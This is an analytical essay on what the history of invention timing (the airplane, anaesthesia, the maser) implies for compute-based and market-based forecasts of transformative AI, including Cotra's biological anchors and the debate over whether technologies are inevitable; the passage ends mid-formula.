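# What the history of invention timing says about predicting when transformative AI arrives

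## What sets the date of an invention

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or human prospects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Researchers' forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. They disagree partly about AI and partly about why technologies arrive when they do, an older question that forecasters rarely spell out.

Three views about what sets the date of an invention underlie most forecasts of transformative AI. The first is that a technology follows soon after the last physical thing it needs becomes good enough and cheap enough. The second is that the physical things often exist already, and the technology arrives when somebody learns how to use them. The third is that investors foresee profitable technologies, so prices and spending change before the technologies arrive. Testing these views against past inventions first requires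 deciding what counts as the date of an invention, which is not obvious.

### Four dates

People use the word "arrive" for at least four different events. The first description is a written account of what a device would do and roughly how. The first working version is one that someone gets to work, perhaps only once and badly. The first useful product comes later, when customers can rely on the device and will pay for it. The wide economic effect comes later still, when enough people use the device to change output, wages or daily life.

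The threshing machine, which separates wheat grains from their husks, took about two centuries to go from idea to wide use. Jason Crawford, in *Why progress was so slow, for so long*, finds a mention of the idea in English royal documents of 1636. Inventors made serious attempts in the 1700s, producing machines that bruised the grain, broke off the ears, or fell apart. Good machines existed by the end of that century, but as of 1800 a single workman named Stevenson had reportedly built almost all of the good ones in England, and farmers did not adopt them widely until around the mid-1800s. Whether the threshing machine came early or late depends on which of these dates you use.

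*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, also splits the arrival of advanced AI into stages. Capability existence is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment is when the ability gets into widely used products. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets or security become measurable. These stages correspond to the first working version, the first useful product and the wide economic effect.

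Transformative AI is defined by its wide economic effect. Holden Karnofsky, who defined the term in 2016, meant AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. But Sarma and colleagues note that most forecasting methods predict capability. A forecast of "transformative AI" therefore tends to date the first working version of a system that the forecaster expects to transform the economy later, and the length of the delay is a separate guess. It could be short, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. It could also be long, as with electricity in American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption.

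AI researchers seem to think of AI's arrival both as the date a capability first exists and as the later date when it changes the economy. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for the full automation of labour only by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap comes from how the survey worded its questions, but it suggests how much a forecast can depend on which date is chosen. Forecasts of AI capability should therefore be compared with events like the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and forecasts of AI's effect on growth with the age of the airliner.

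### Two gates

Crawford's work on inventions that came late implies that a technology arrives only once it is technically possible and has a market, meaning people who want it enough to pay and some means of funding, making and delivering it.

The technical gate is hard to pass because a device that works in principle may still be useless. *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, an essay on Crawford's blog, The Roots of Progress, gives the example of Hero's engine, a small steam turbine known in antiquity. It produced hardly any turning force; by one analysis, James Watt's engine had 250,000 times more. Some people nevertheless conclude from Hero's engine that the Romans could have had steam power.

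The market gate accounts for a good part of the threshing machine's delay. A craftsman of the 1300s who came up with a workable design would have had no patent office, no investors, no newspaper to advertise in and only rutted roads for deliveries. He would have earned more making clockwork novelties for aristocrats. Crawford also blames technical obstacles, since wood was too soft for precision work and metal too expensive, so the two gates are not always easy to separate.

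The technical gate has two parts. An enabling input is a material, component, energy source or quantity of computation that the invention cannot work without. Complementary knowledge is the scientific, engineering or organisational know-how that turns available inputs into a working and useful technology. Crawford's best-documented case, the electronic computer, shows how hard it can be to tell which of the two was missing. ENIAC, completed in 1945, multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the Harvard Mark I, a slightly earlier machine that relied on magnetic relays. ENIAC was faster because it used vacuum tube amplifiers, which date from 1907, and Crawford is confident that no practical computer could have come before them. It is much less clear why the computer took another 38 years. ENIAC used more than 17,000 tubes, so it may have had to wait for more reliable ones, which would be an input.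 Crawford allows that the only thing missing may instead have been a key insight, which would be knowledge.

An invention's feasibility date is the earliest date at which a capable team could have built a working version with what was then available. The waiting time is the number of years between the feasibility date and the actual invention. The binding constraint is the last requirement to be met before the invention becomes possible. ENIAC's waiting time was 38 years if the vacuum tubes of 1907 were good enough to build it, and shorter if it needed better tubes that came later.

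Crawford would not be surprised if a product went on sale ten or more years after the key technology that enabled it, or twenty to thirty years after if the enabler was a scientific discovery, because ideas have to spread and people have to find money, materials and time. The writer Brian Potter has surveyed such waits across many inventions. Crawford also warns that a quick look at an invention's main parts can make it seem feasible earlier than it was. For example, the first ancestor of the bicycle looks as if it needed only wood and iron, both ancient materials, but it reportedly also used brass ball bearings.

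### The airplane

The airplane is a good case because its inventors recorded what they lacked and when they got it. The airplane had four main technical requirements.

| Requirement | Type | When met |
|---|---|---|
| Principle of the fixed wing | Complementary knowledge | 1799–1809 |
| Engine of roughly 10 horsepower weighing under about 200 pounds | Enabling input | 1901 at the latest |
| Reliable figures for the lift of a wing | Complementary knowledge | Late 1901 |
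| Control in pitch, roll and yaw | Complementary knowledge | 1902 in gliders, 1905 in full |

Sir George Cayley, a Yorkshire squire, worked out the principle of powered flight. According to the biographical sketch *George Cayley*, he had grasped by 1799 that lift must balance weight and thrust must overcome drag. Ten years later, his *On Aerial Navigation* reduced the whole problem to making "a surface support a given weight by the application of power" to the air. Cayley thought the only thing missing was a "first mover", an engine with more power for its weight than muscle. He roughly estimated that a one-horsepower steam engine, with coal and water for an hour, would weigh about 160 pounds. He considered balance and steering already solved, having watched a large unpowered glider sail down from a hilltop. So the person best informed about flight in 1809 thought the engine was the binding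 constraint. He was right that no suitable engine existed, but he was much too optimistic about the rest.

By the end of the nineteenth century, the engine was largely no longer the obstacle to flight. In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright divided the problem into wings, power, and balance and steering, and judged that only balance and steering remained unsolved. An 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground in the 1890s but then failed because nobody could steer it. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, quotes Wright's remark in the same lecture that several builders had already made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights could use a much heavier engine for the same power. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they recall writing to motor builders at the end of 1902 to ask for 8 horsepower in no more than 200 pounds,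 or 25 pounds per horsepower. NASA's *Powered Aircraft (1903–1905)* gives the requirement as 8 to 10 horsepower.

The Wright brothers tried to buy an engine, but most of the companies replied that they were too busy, and the brothers distrusted the rating of the one motor on offer. Hobbs points out that their specification was well above average for the time and that manufacturers had little reason to take an order for one or two engines. So the brothers built their own with their mechanic, Charles Taylor, and had it running on the test block six weeks after they began the design. Its output settled at 12 horsepower, and Orville Wright later estimated that a motor of that size should have produced more than twice as much. The lack of a suitable engine was not what had been delaying flight, since a mediocre one was enough and a bicycle shop could build it in six weeks.

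The figures for lift had been a worse problem. A designer of 1900 calculated the lift of a wing in pounds as

L = k × V² × A × c

where V is the speed of the wind in miles per hour and A the wing area in square feet. The constant k is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat square foot, and c is a coefficient for the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. The Wrights took c from the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had measured curved wings and then flown gliders until a crash killed him in 1896. On these numbers their glider of 1901, with 308 square feet of wing, should have carried itself and a pilot, 240 pounds in all, in a 17-mile wind at an angle of three degrees: 0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 comes to 243. It lifted scarcely a third of that.

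Three errors had multiplied. The brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent high, and the formula enlarged that error by squaring the speed. The accepted value of k, 0.005, was too large; as NASA recounts, the Wrights settled on 0.0033, close to the modern 0.00326. Lilienthal's coefficient at three degrees was nearly 50 per cent larger than the one they measured. Correcting all three errors reduces the 243 pounds to about 80. Lilienthal's tables were accurate for his own short, elliptical wings but misled anyone who applied them to long rectangular ones. The Wrights discovered this in the autumn of 1901, when they built a wind tunnel and tested about fifty model wings.

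The remaining problem was control, since a pilot has to be able to pitch the nose up and down, roll the aircraft from side to side and yaw it left or right. Earlier builders had mostly tried to make a machine that righted itself, usually by setting the wings in a shallow V, which worked well in calm air but made the aircraft swing about in wind. Lilienthal balanced by shifting his body weight, which becomes less effective as wings get bigger. The Wrights used a movable surface in front to control pitch and twisted the wings to control roll, so the correcting force came from the wind and increased with the size of the machine.

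In 1901, twisting the wings had an unexpected effect. The wing at the steeper angle, which should have risen, met more resistance, slowed down and dropped, and the glider turned the wrong way. After the 1901 season, Wilbur privately estimated that human flight was fifty years away. A fixed fin at the back made the problem worse. The brothers solved it with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides with the new machine, some of them against a wind of 36 miles an hour.

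The Wrights discovered another gap late in their work. They had assumed they could borrow a theory of the propeller from marine engineers, but there wasn't one. After some months of argument they worked out their own, and their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed. This helped, but it was probably not decisive. With an older propeller, at about 50 per cent, the engine they ended up with would still have delivered 6 horsepower of useful work, more than the 5.3 they would have got from the 8-horsepower engine they originally planned, even with the better propeller.

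Control was therefore the binding constraint, and the Wrights made their first powered flight about 14 months after they had control working in a glider. The wait between feasibility and invention depends on whether a "capable team" must start with the necessary knowledge or may do its own research. If it must start with the knowledge, powered flight became feasible in the autumn of 1902, and the wait was about 14 months. If it may do the research, flight became feasible once a light enough engine existed, which was by 1901 at the latest and probably some time in the 1890s, so the wait could be as long as ten years. The longer figure seems fairer, because a good workshop in 1895 had everything needed to make the Wrights' gliders and wind tunnel, and the bicycle business that paid for their work brought in at most about $3,000 a year.

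Few people in the 1890s were working on the right problem, which was control. Hiram Maxim, who spent $100,000 on a steam-driven machine, and Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution both worked on power first. The Wrights called this "mounting delicate and costly machinery on wings which no one knew how to manage". Lilienthal had cared about control, but the Wrights estimated that he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. By 1900 Lilienthal was dead, Maxim had given up, and the public classed believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion.

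The Wrights flew the first working version of the airplane on 17 December 1903, but its flights lasted only 12 to 59 seconds and it bucked up and down. Its successor sometimes rolled over in turns. By October 1905 the brothers had cured both faults and could fly nearly 25 miles, staying up for more than half an hour. Crawford defines inventing a thing as inventing a practical version of it, and so would presumably date the airplane from then. The market gate began to matter only at that point, because the Wrights had taken up flying as a sport, at their own expense and without expecting to get the money back. By 1908 they had a contract with the United States government for a machine that could carry two men at 40 miles an hour. Air travel took decades more to reach a scale that mattered to the economy.

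### Forecasting from inputs and from prices

Two kinds of AI forecast make especially definite assumptions about what sets the date of an invention. One kind, the compute-threshold forecast, starts from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, which researchers count in floating-point operations. The forecaster estimates how much compute an AI with a given ability would require, often by comparison with the human brain, and projects when developers will have that much "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is the most influential example.

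A market-based forecast infers what investors expect of AI from bond yields, share prices or investment. The usual argument is that if investors thought AI would soon make people much richer, they would have less reason to save now, and the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation, would rise. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a genuine signal because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong.

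Neither approach would have done well on the airplane. In the 1890s, the closest equivalent to a compute threshold was horsepower per pound, and someone tracking it would have predicted flight some years too soon, as many people did. Someone watching market prices in 1902 would have found no sign of the Wright brothers, who were pursuing flight as a hobby in North Carolina. But the airplane is only one invention, and an especially hard case for the market approach. The broader question is which of these methods would have worked on past inventions if people had tried them at the time.

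## The view that the last missing input sets the date

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers found sunspots in 1611, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both devised a telephone in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas wanted to know whether inventions are inevitable once a society has the parts. Ogburn thought people with boats and steam engines would very probably invent the steamboat. He was less sure about the wheel, which may have been invented only once. He also admitted that nobody could describe the conditions behind an invention fully enough to say exactly when it would appear.

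Another sociologist, Robert Merton (1963), gave the best-known statement of the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He pointed out that people kept rediscovering this idea too, and that Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had all stated it.

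Merton's conditions include knowledge and attention as well as tools, so they only partly support the view that a physical input sets the date. A multiple invention suggests that the inventors shared something that made the invention possible, but that could be a cheap new material or a theory they had all read. It is also weak evidence that the invention came soon after it became possible, since both inventors could have been fifty years late.

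In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly separates two meanings of "inevitable". In the weak sense, somebody will eventually build a prototype of almost anything that can be built. In the strong sense, the technology comes into general use whatever people choose. His example is the picture phone. An artist sketched one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated prototypes in 1938, and AT&T put them in New York phone booths after the 1964 World's Fair. AT&T never had more than about 500 subscribers and gave up ten years later. Video calls were free but still uncommon when Kelly wrote, around 2009, and have since become ordinary. Widespread use therefore came at least seventy years after the first working version.

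Kelly thinks that technologies come in a roughly fixed order, with metalworking before electricity and electricity before global communications, but that people can choose their form. According to American Scientist's summary of his later book, he considers the light bulb inevitable but not the details of its design. A forecaster needs to know how long each step takes as well as the order.

### The technology tree

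In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now decides. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions depend on earlier ones. Telescopes required lens grinding, and electric lighting required a way to generate electricity. In their view, these dependencies form a tree that no one designed, so inventors can only discover what it contains. As evidence, they cite inventions that different people made independently at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Hans von Ohain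 reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Barnett and colleagues conclude that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist, and they cite GPT-4 as a recent example.

Barnett and colleagues also cite isolated societies as evidence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and their ancestors had been isolated from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigated farms, cities on a grid, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies tend to find it.

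The last part of the argument is that if a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, those who refuse it fall behind. Barnett and colleagues think AI is an extreme case because a machine could in principle do any task.

The comparison with the Aztecs is better evidence about which technologies appear than about when they appear. When the Spanish arrived with steel, people in Spain had been working iron for some two thousand years, while the Aztecs did not smelt it at all. Two societies can develop much the same technologies and still reach a given one millennia apart. The multiple inventions are more useful for timing, but they mostly come from inventors who shared a scientific literature and an industrial economy.

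### From an input to a date

A compute-threshold forecast turns this view into a date with a short formula. If developers can put an amount C of effective compute into one training run today, and this grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years they can use C × g^t. Setting that equal to the requirement and solving for t gives

years to wait = log(compute required / compute now) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

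"Compute required" is the number of FLOP needed to train the system with today's methods. "Compute now" is the size of the largest training run developers can currently carry out. The yearly growth is the product of three growth factors: how much developers will spend, how much calculation a dollar buys, and how much each calculation achieves as methods improve. The logarithms are needed because growth compounds yearly.

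Suppose transformative AI requires a million times the effective compute developers have now, and effective compute doubles every year. The wait is then 20 years. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the wait is only about 23 years. But if effective compute quadruples every year, the original requirement is met in 10 years. A forecaster can therefore get a useful date despite a large error in the requirement, but not despite a moderate error in the growth rate.

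### Brains as yardsticks

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, was reasoning this way by 1974. He had found that the computers of the time were far too slow even for simple vision, and he asked how much faster a computer would need to be to do the work of a whole brain. His history of his forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), records how his answer changed.

| Date of forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | What would provide them | When |
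|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's later estimates, explained in the book extract *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, whose function scientists understood fairly well. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second.

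Moravec's estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold in about twenty years, but his last revision hardly moved the date because computing had also been getting cheaper faster than he expected. The early forecasts were wrong instead because nobody paid for an AI project on the scale of Apollo. By the 1980s Moravec was asking when ordinary researchers could afford the machine. That forecast doesn't depend on politics, but it puts the date much later.

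*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, used a larger requirement and faster growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed that the power of computers, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build them, W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

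V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t)

This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added exponentially growing budgets for computing, which make the growth rate itself rise. He thought the historical record supported this, because computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. He put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match that around 2023.

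In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), Kurzweil called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and expected researchers to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029, about nine years after the hardware. He expected the software to come from copying the brain, using scans that would also improve exponentially. Much of his forecast therefore depends on complementary knowledge arriving on a schedule like that of computer chips.

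### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the compute needed to run a mind. By 2020 it was clear that training a large neural network takes vastly more compute than running it once, and Ajeya Cotra built her forecast around training. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative if run in many copies.

Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gives the typical requirement under each anchor, assuming 2020 methods.

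| Anchor | What it takes as the model for training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15 or 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
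| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15 or 20% |
| Evolution | All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Published summaries disagree about whether the short or the long horizon got the larger weight. Cotra kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

Cotra's forecast depends mostly on the neural network anchors. She began with an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second, then multiplied this by ten, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. A network that does this much computation would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. She used published relationships between a network's size and the data it needs to estimate that this one would have to learn from roughly 10^13 examples.

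The remaining unknown is how long each example lasts, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much a model must do before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. This may take a second for predicting the next word, but months for running a research project. Each extra second of horizon adds about 10^30 FLOP to her requirement. She allowed anything from one second to 32 years, so she regarded the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

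The other anchors are cruder. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implied that the AI systems of 2020 should already have been close to transforming the economy.

She then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed somebody would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, and that this spending would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and better methods would halve the amount required every two to three years. Together, these trends would make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

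With her figures, the formula gives a date of 2044. A run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $1 million in 2020, so with cheaper chips and better methods, $1 billion in 2025 would buy about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by 2020 standards. The medium-horizon requirement is about 20 million times larger, and at 2.5-fold growth a year, reaching it would take about 19 years.

Cotra's full model gave a later date because it also put weight on harder anchors and let the trends level off. It gave about an 8 per cent chance that a developer could afford the training run before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100, with even odds by 2052. Cotra did not assume that transformative AI would arrive as soon as a developer could afford to train it. Problems with data, reliability or regulation could delay it, and a cheaper route could bring it forward. She guessed that these roughly cancelled out and rounded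 her median to 2050, though she thought a reasonable person could put it anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Cotra's growth rates did not depend on what AI could do. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the work of AI research makes effective compute grow faster. The growth rate in the formula then rises as developers approach the threshold, so a forecaster has to calculate each year's values from the previous year's.

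Davidson replaced the single threshold with a range. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated how much more effective compute the second kind of AI would need and how quickly developers would get it. He predicted that the transition would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year, the blog Astral Codex Ten reports. The revised model also moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

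Ten years is a large change for one added mechanism to make. The mechanism also gives the model an intermediate stage that people can check. If AI can do a fifth of cognitive work and progress does not speed up, the feedback is weaker than Davidson thought.

### What has to be true

The accuracy of a compute-threshold forecast depends on its assumption that compute is the binding constraint. Cotra had reasons to assume this. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many successful deep learning methods decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. Performance also improved in a regular way as developers trained larger models. But people in the 1890s also had reasons to watch engines for signs that flight was near, so having such reasons doesn't guarantee that the assumption is correct.

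The forecaster must also be able to estimate the requirement before anyone has met it. The Wright brothers could calculate how much power they needed from the weight, speed and air resistance of their machine, but the formula and tables they started with overstated lift threefold. AI has no such equation relating FLOP to the ability to do a job, so forecasters use the brain as a guide. Cotra's anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, which is more than thirty years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Her median depends heavily on the weights she gave them, which she chose by judgement.

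The input's growth must also be predictable. Computing costs had a long and fairly steady record, which Moravec and Cotra could reasonably extend, but algorithmic progress was much harder to predict. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The study she relied on found that the compute needed for one image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not directly measure what they were trying to improve. Her argument was sensible, but according to Astral Codex Ten, it led to the largest error in her forecast.

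### Whether societies can refuse

Societies seem to have rejected some technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams do much the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception. But a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about a generation.

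In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago criticizes their case section by section. Drago also has a stake in the dispute, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company building AI to help people stay economically useful. His best historical example comes from the same societies that Barnett and colleagues use. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but built no carts, even where they had long paved roads. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow. If he is right, Mesoamericans had the inputs and the basic knowledge for a useful invention and still did not develop it.

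Drago also argues that societies can make technologies arrive sooner. Governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with coal, and the United States reached the Moon through a programme that ordinary commercial incentives would not have produced. He thinks the same is true of AI, since Google published the research behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI.

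His most serious charge is that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once they are possible, then limit this to technologies with a decisive advantage. If a society does without a technology, they can always say that its advantage was not decisive.

The charge is fair for past cases, where everyone knows the outcome. It is weaker for AI, because Barnett and colleagues have said in advance that AI's advantage is decisive. They would be wrong if the leading countries gave up AI for fifty years. Their distinction between technologies with and without substitutes is also useful, and Drago's examples do not refute it. The wheelbarrow gives a modest advantage. Renewable energy and Apollo show that money can change the date of a technology. Compute forecasters already accept this, since spending is one factor in the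 growth rate.

### How far delay could move the date

Barnett and colleagues concede that societies may be able to delay a transformative technology, though not to forgo it. This matters a great deal for forecasting, because an inevitable technology can still come decades later than it might have.

By Cotra's figures, the medium-horizon requirement was about 19 years away in 2025 if spending kept growing and chips and methods kept improving. If governments had frozen spending on training runs at $1 billion, while chips and methods kept improving, the wait would have been about 30 years. If chips had also stopped getting cheaper, better methods alone would never have met the requirement, because Cotra assumed they could cut it by a factor of 100,000 at most.

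The same freeze causes a shorter delay when developers are closer to the threshold. With only a tenfold gap left, freezing spending would add less than two years. A temporary ban on large training runs could cause an even shorter delay. If chips and methods kept improving during the ban, and the ban ended before developers would otherwise have reached the threshold, one large run could make up most of the lost ground. The ban would have much effect only if it lasted past the date when the invention was due, or if it also slowed the improvement of chips and methods.

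History gives only a rough idea of how long such restraint can last. Barnett and colleagues and Drago discuss few cases, and each side chose its cases to make a point. American controls on encryption held for about five years and leaked throughout. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century did not stop smugglers from taking the designs abroad. The world has gone without human cloning for about a generation, nearly as long as the wait for transformative AI that Cotra forecast in 2020. AI resembles encryption more than cloning in how quickly its users benefit, but large training runs need big data centres and specialised chips, which are much harder to smuggle than software.

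## The view that missing knowledge sets the date

In Cotra's model, knowledge arrives steadily, with better methods halving the compute required every two or three years. The opposing view is that knowledge arrives unevenly and often last, so a society can have every material an invention needs and still not make it for decades or even centuries.

Anaesthesia is one example. The economic historian Joel Mokyr recounts in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001) that chemists first made ether in 1540. Humphry Davy suggested in 1799 that laughing gas might be useful in surgery, and a journal reported in 1818 that ether had a similar effect. Yet no surgeon used ether until 1842, when Crawford Long removed a diseased toe from an enslaved boy in Georgia. A dentist publicised the method in 1846, and within a few years it had transformed surgery. Mokyr thinks this could have happened a century earlier.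 Patients had always wanted relief from pain, and surgeons weren't waiting for science to explain ether, since nobody knew how it worked in the 1840s either.

### Knowledge, technique and selection

Mokyr distinguishes useful knowledge, which is what people know about how nature behaves, from techniques, which are instructions for getting a result. Useful knowledge covers much more than science and includes, for example, a breeder's knowledge that big horses tend to have big foals. Mokyr argues that a technology comes into use only if the underlying knowledge exists, somebody turns it into a technique, and society selects it.

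China seems to have lacked the knowledge needed to invent optical instruments. A tenth-century Chinese book describes four types of lens, but nobody there went on to invent spectacles or microscopes. Glass was expensive, but Mokyr mainly blames the lack of Greek geometry, which Arab and European students of lenses relied on. After Jesuits brought European optics to China in the seventeenth century, Chinese craftsmen soon made microscopes. This is close to an experiment, because the knowledge changed while the materials and skills presumably stayed much the same.

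With ether, people had enough knowledge but took three centuries to turn that knowledge into a technique. Societies can also fail to select a technique that is ready and useful. Religious restrictions kept the printing press out of the Islamic world for centuries, and Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms.

Knowledge can also depend on inputs. The electromagnetic telegraph followed from Hans Oersted's discovery that an electric current moves a compass needle, which Mokyr dates to 1819. Mokyr thinks what came next was close to inevitable. But Oersted could not have done the experiment without the battery, which was then about twenty years old. The telegraph could therefore also fairly count as an example of inputs setting the date.

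Mokyr puts the argument in terms of probability. If T is a technique and K is the knowledge behind it, then

P(T) = P(T | K) × P(K) + P(T | no K) × P(no K)

P(T | K) is the chance that the technique appears if people have the knowledge. The last term covers lucky accidents. In Mokyr's view, multiple inventions show only that P(T | K) was high. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult both knew the electrochemistry of the 1880s and both invented the same smelting process, so the process was probably likely given that knowledge. Their coincidence is little evidence of how likely the electrochemistry itself was. A long chain of likely steps is also less certain than each step alone. If each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of following the last, the whole chain has only about a 60 per cent chance.

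This answers Barnett and colleagues better for the distant past than for the next decade. Mokyr mainly asks whether the Industrial Revolution had to happen, and over several centuries P(K) matters a great deal. Someone forecasting AI starts with everything researchers already know, so fewer steps remain, though nobody can be sure how many.

### The maser

The maser, a device that produces very pure microwaves, combined two ideas that had been around for decades. Albert Einstein supplied one of them in 1917. He showed that when radiation of the right frequency strikes a molecule in a high-energy state, the molecule can release its energy as more of the same radiation. Physicists call this stimulated emission. In principle it can amplify a signal, but molecules in the low-energy state absorb the same radiation, and in any gas at a steady temperature they are more numerous:

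number in high state / number in low state = e^(−hf/kT)

Here h and k are constants of physics, f is the frequency and T is the temperature. The ratio is always below one, so the gas absorbs more than it emits. For the ammonia molecules in the first maser, it is about 0.996 at room temperature. A slight change in the numbers would be enough to reverse the balance, but heating the gas can never do it. Physicists were used to thinking about matter at a steady temperature, and mostly treated stimulated emission as a small correction.

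Radio engineers had the other idea, feedback. Since about 1912 they had built oscillators by feeding part of an amplifier's output back into its input, so that the signal sustained itself. They wanted to generate shorter and shorter waves, but the parts needed for this became impractically small. Few of them had any reason to study the quantum theory of molecules.

The physicist Charles Townes knew both fields. He had designed radar at Bell Labs during the Second World War and afterwards studied how ammonia absorbs microwaves. In April 1951 he was in Washington for a meeting of a committee on generating millimetre waves, which had made little progress. Sitting on a park bench before the meeting, he realised that molecules could generate the waves. An electric field could separate the high-energy ammonia molecules from the rest. They would then enter a metal cavity that reflected their radiation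 back through them, providing the feedback. Two senior colleagues at Columbia University urged him to give up, but he, James Gordon and Herbert Zeiger had a maser running in April 1954.

The idea for the maser came 34 years after Einstein's paper. That figure overstates the wait, because a maser also needs good microwave equipment, which became widely available only with wartime radar. If a maser became feasible in the early 1940s, the wait was closer to ten years. Other people were also getting close. Joseph Weber described a microwave amplifier based on stimulated emission in 1952, and Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were developing a similar device in Moscow. Radar work had also taught physicists practical electronics, so the war may have supplied both the missing equipment and the missing knowledge.

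Bresnahan (2010), in *Generality, Recombination and Re-Use*, offers a general reason why people miss such combinations. He is writing about office computing, but the problem is similar: people know their own field's possibilities and not those of others. In his model, an inventor's expected profit is

V × λ × K − r

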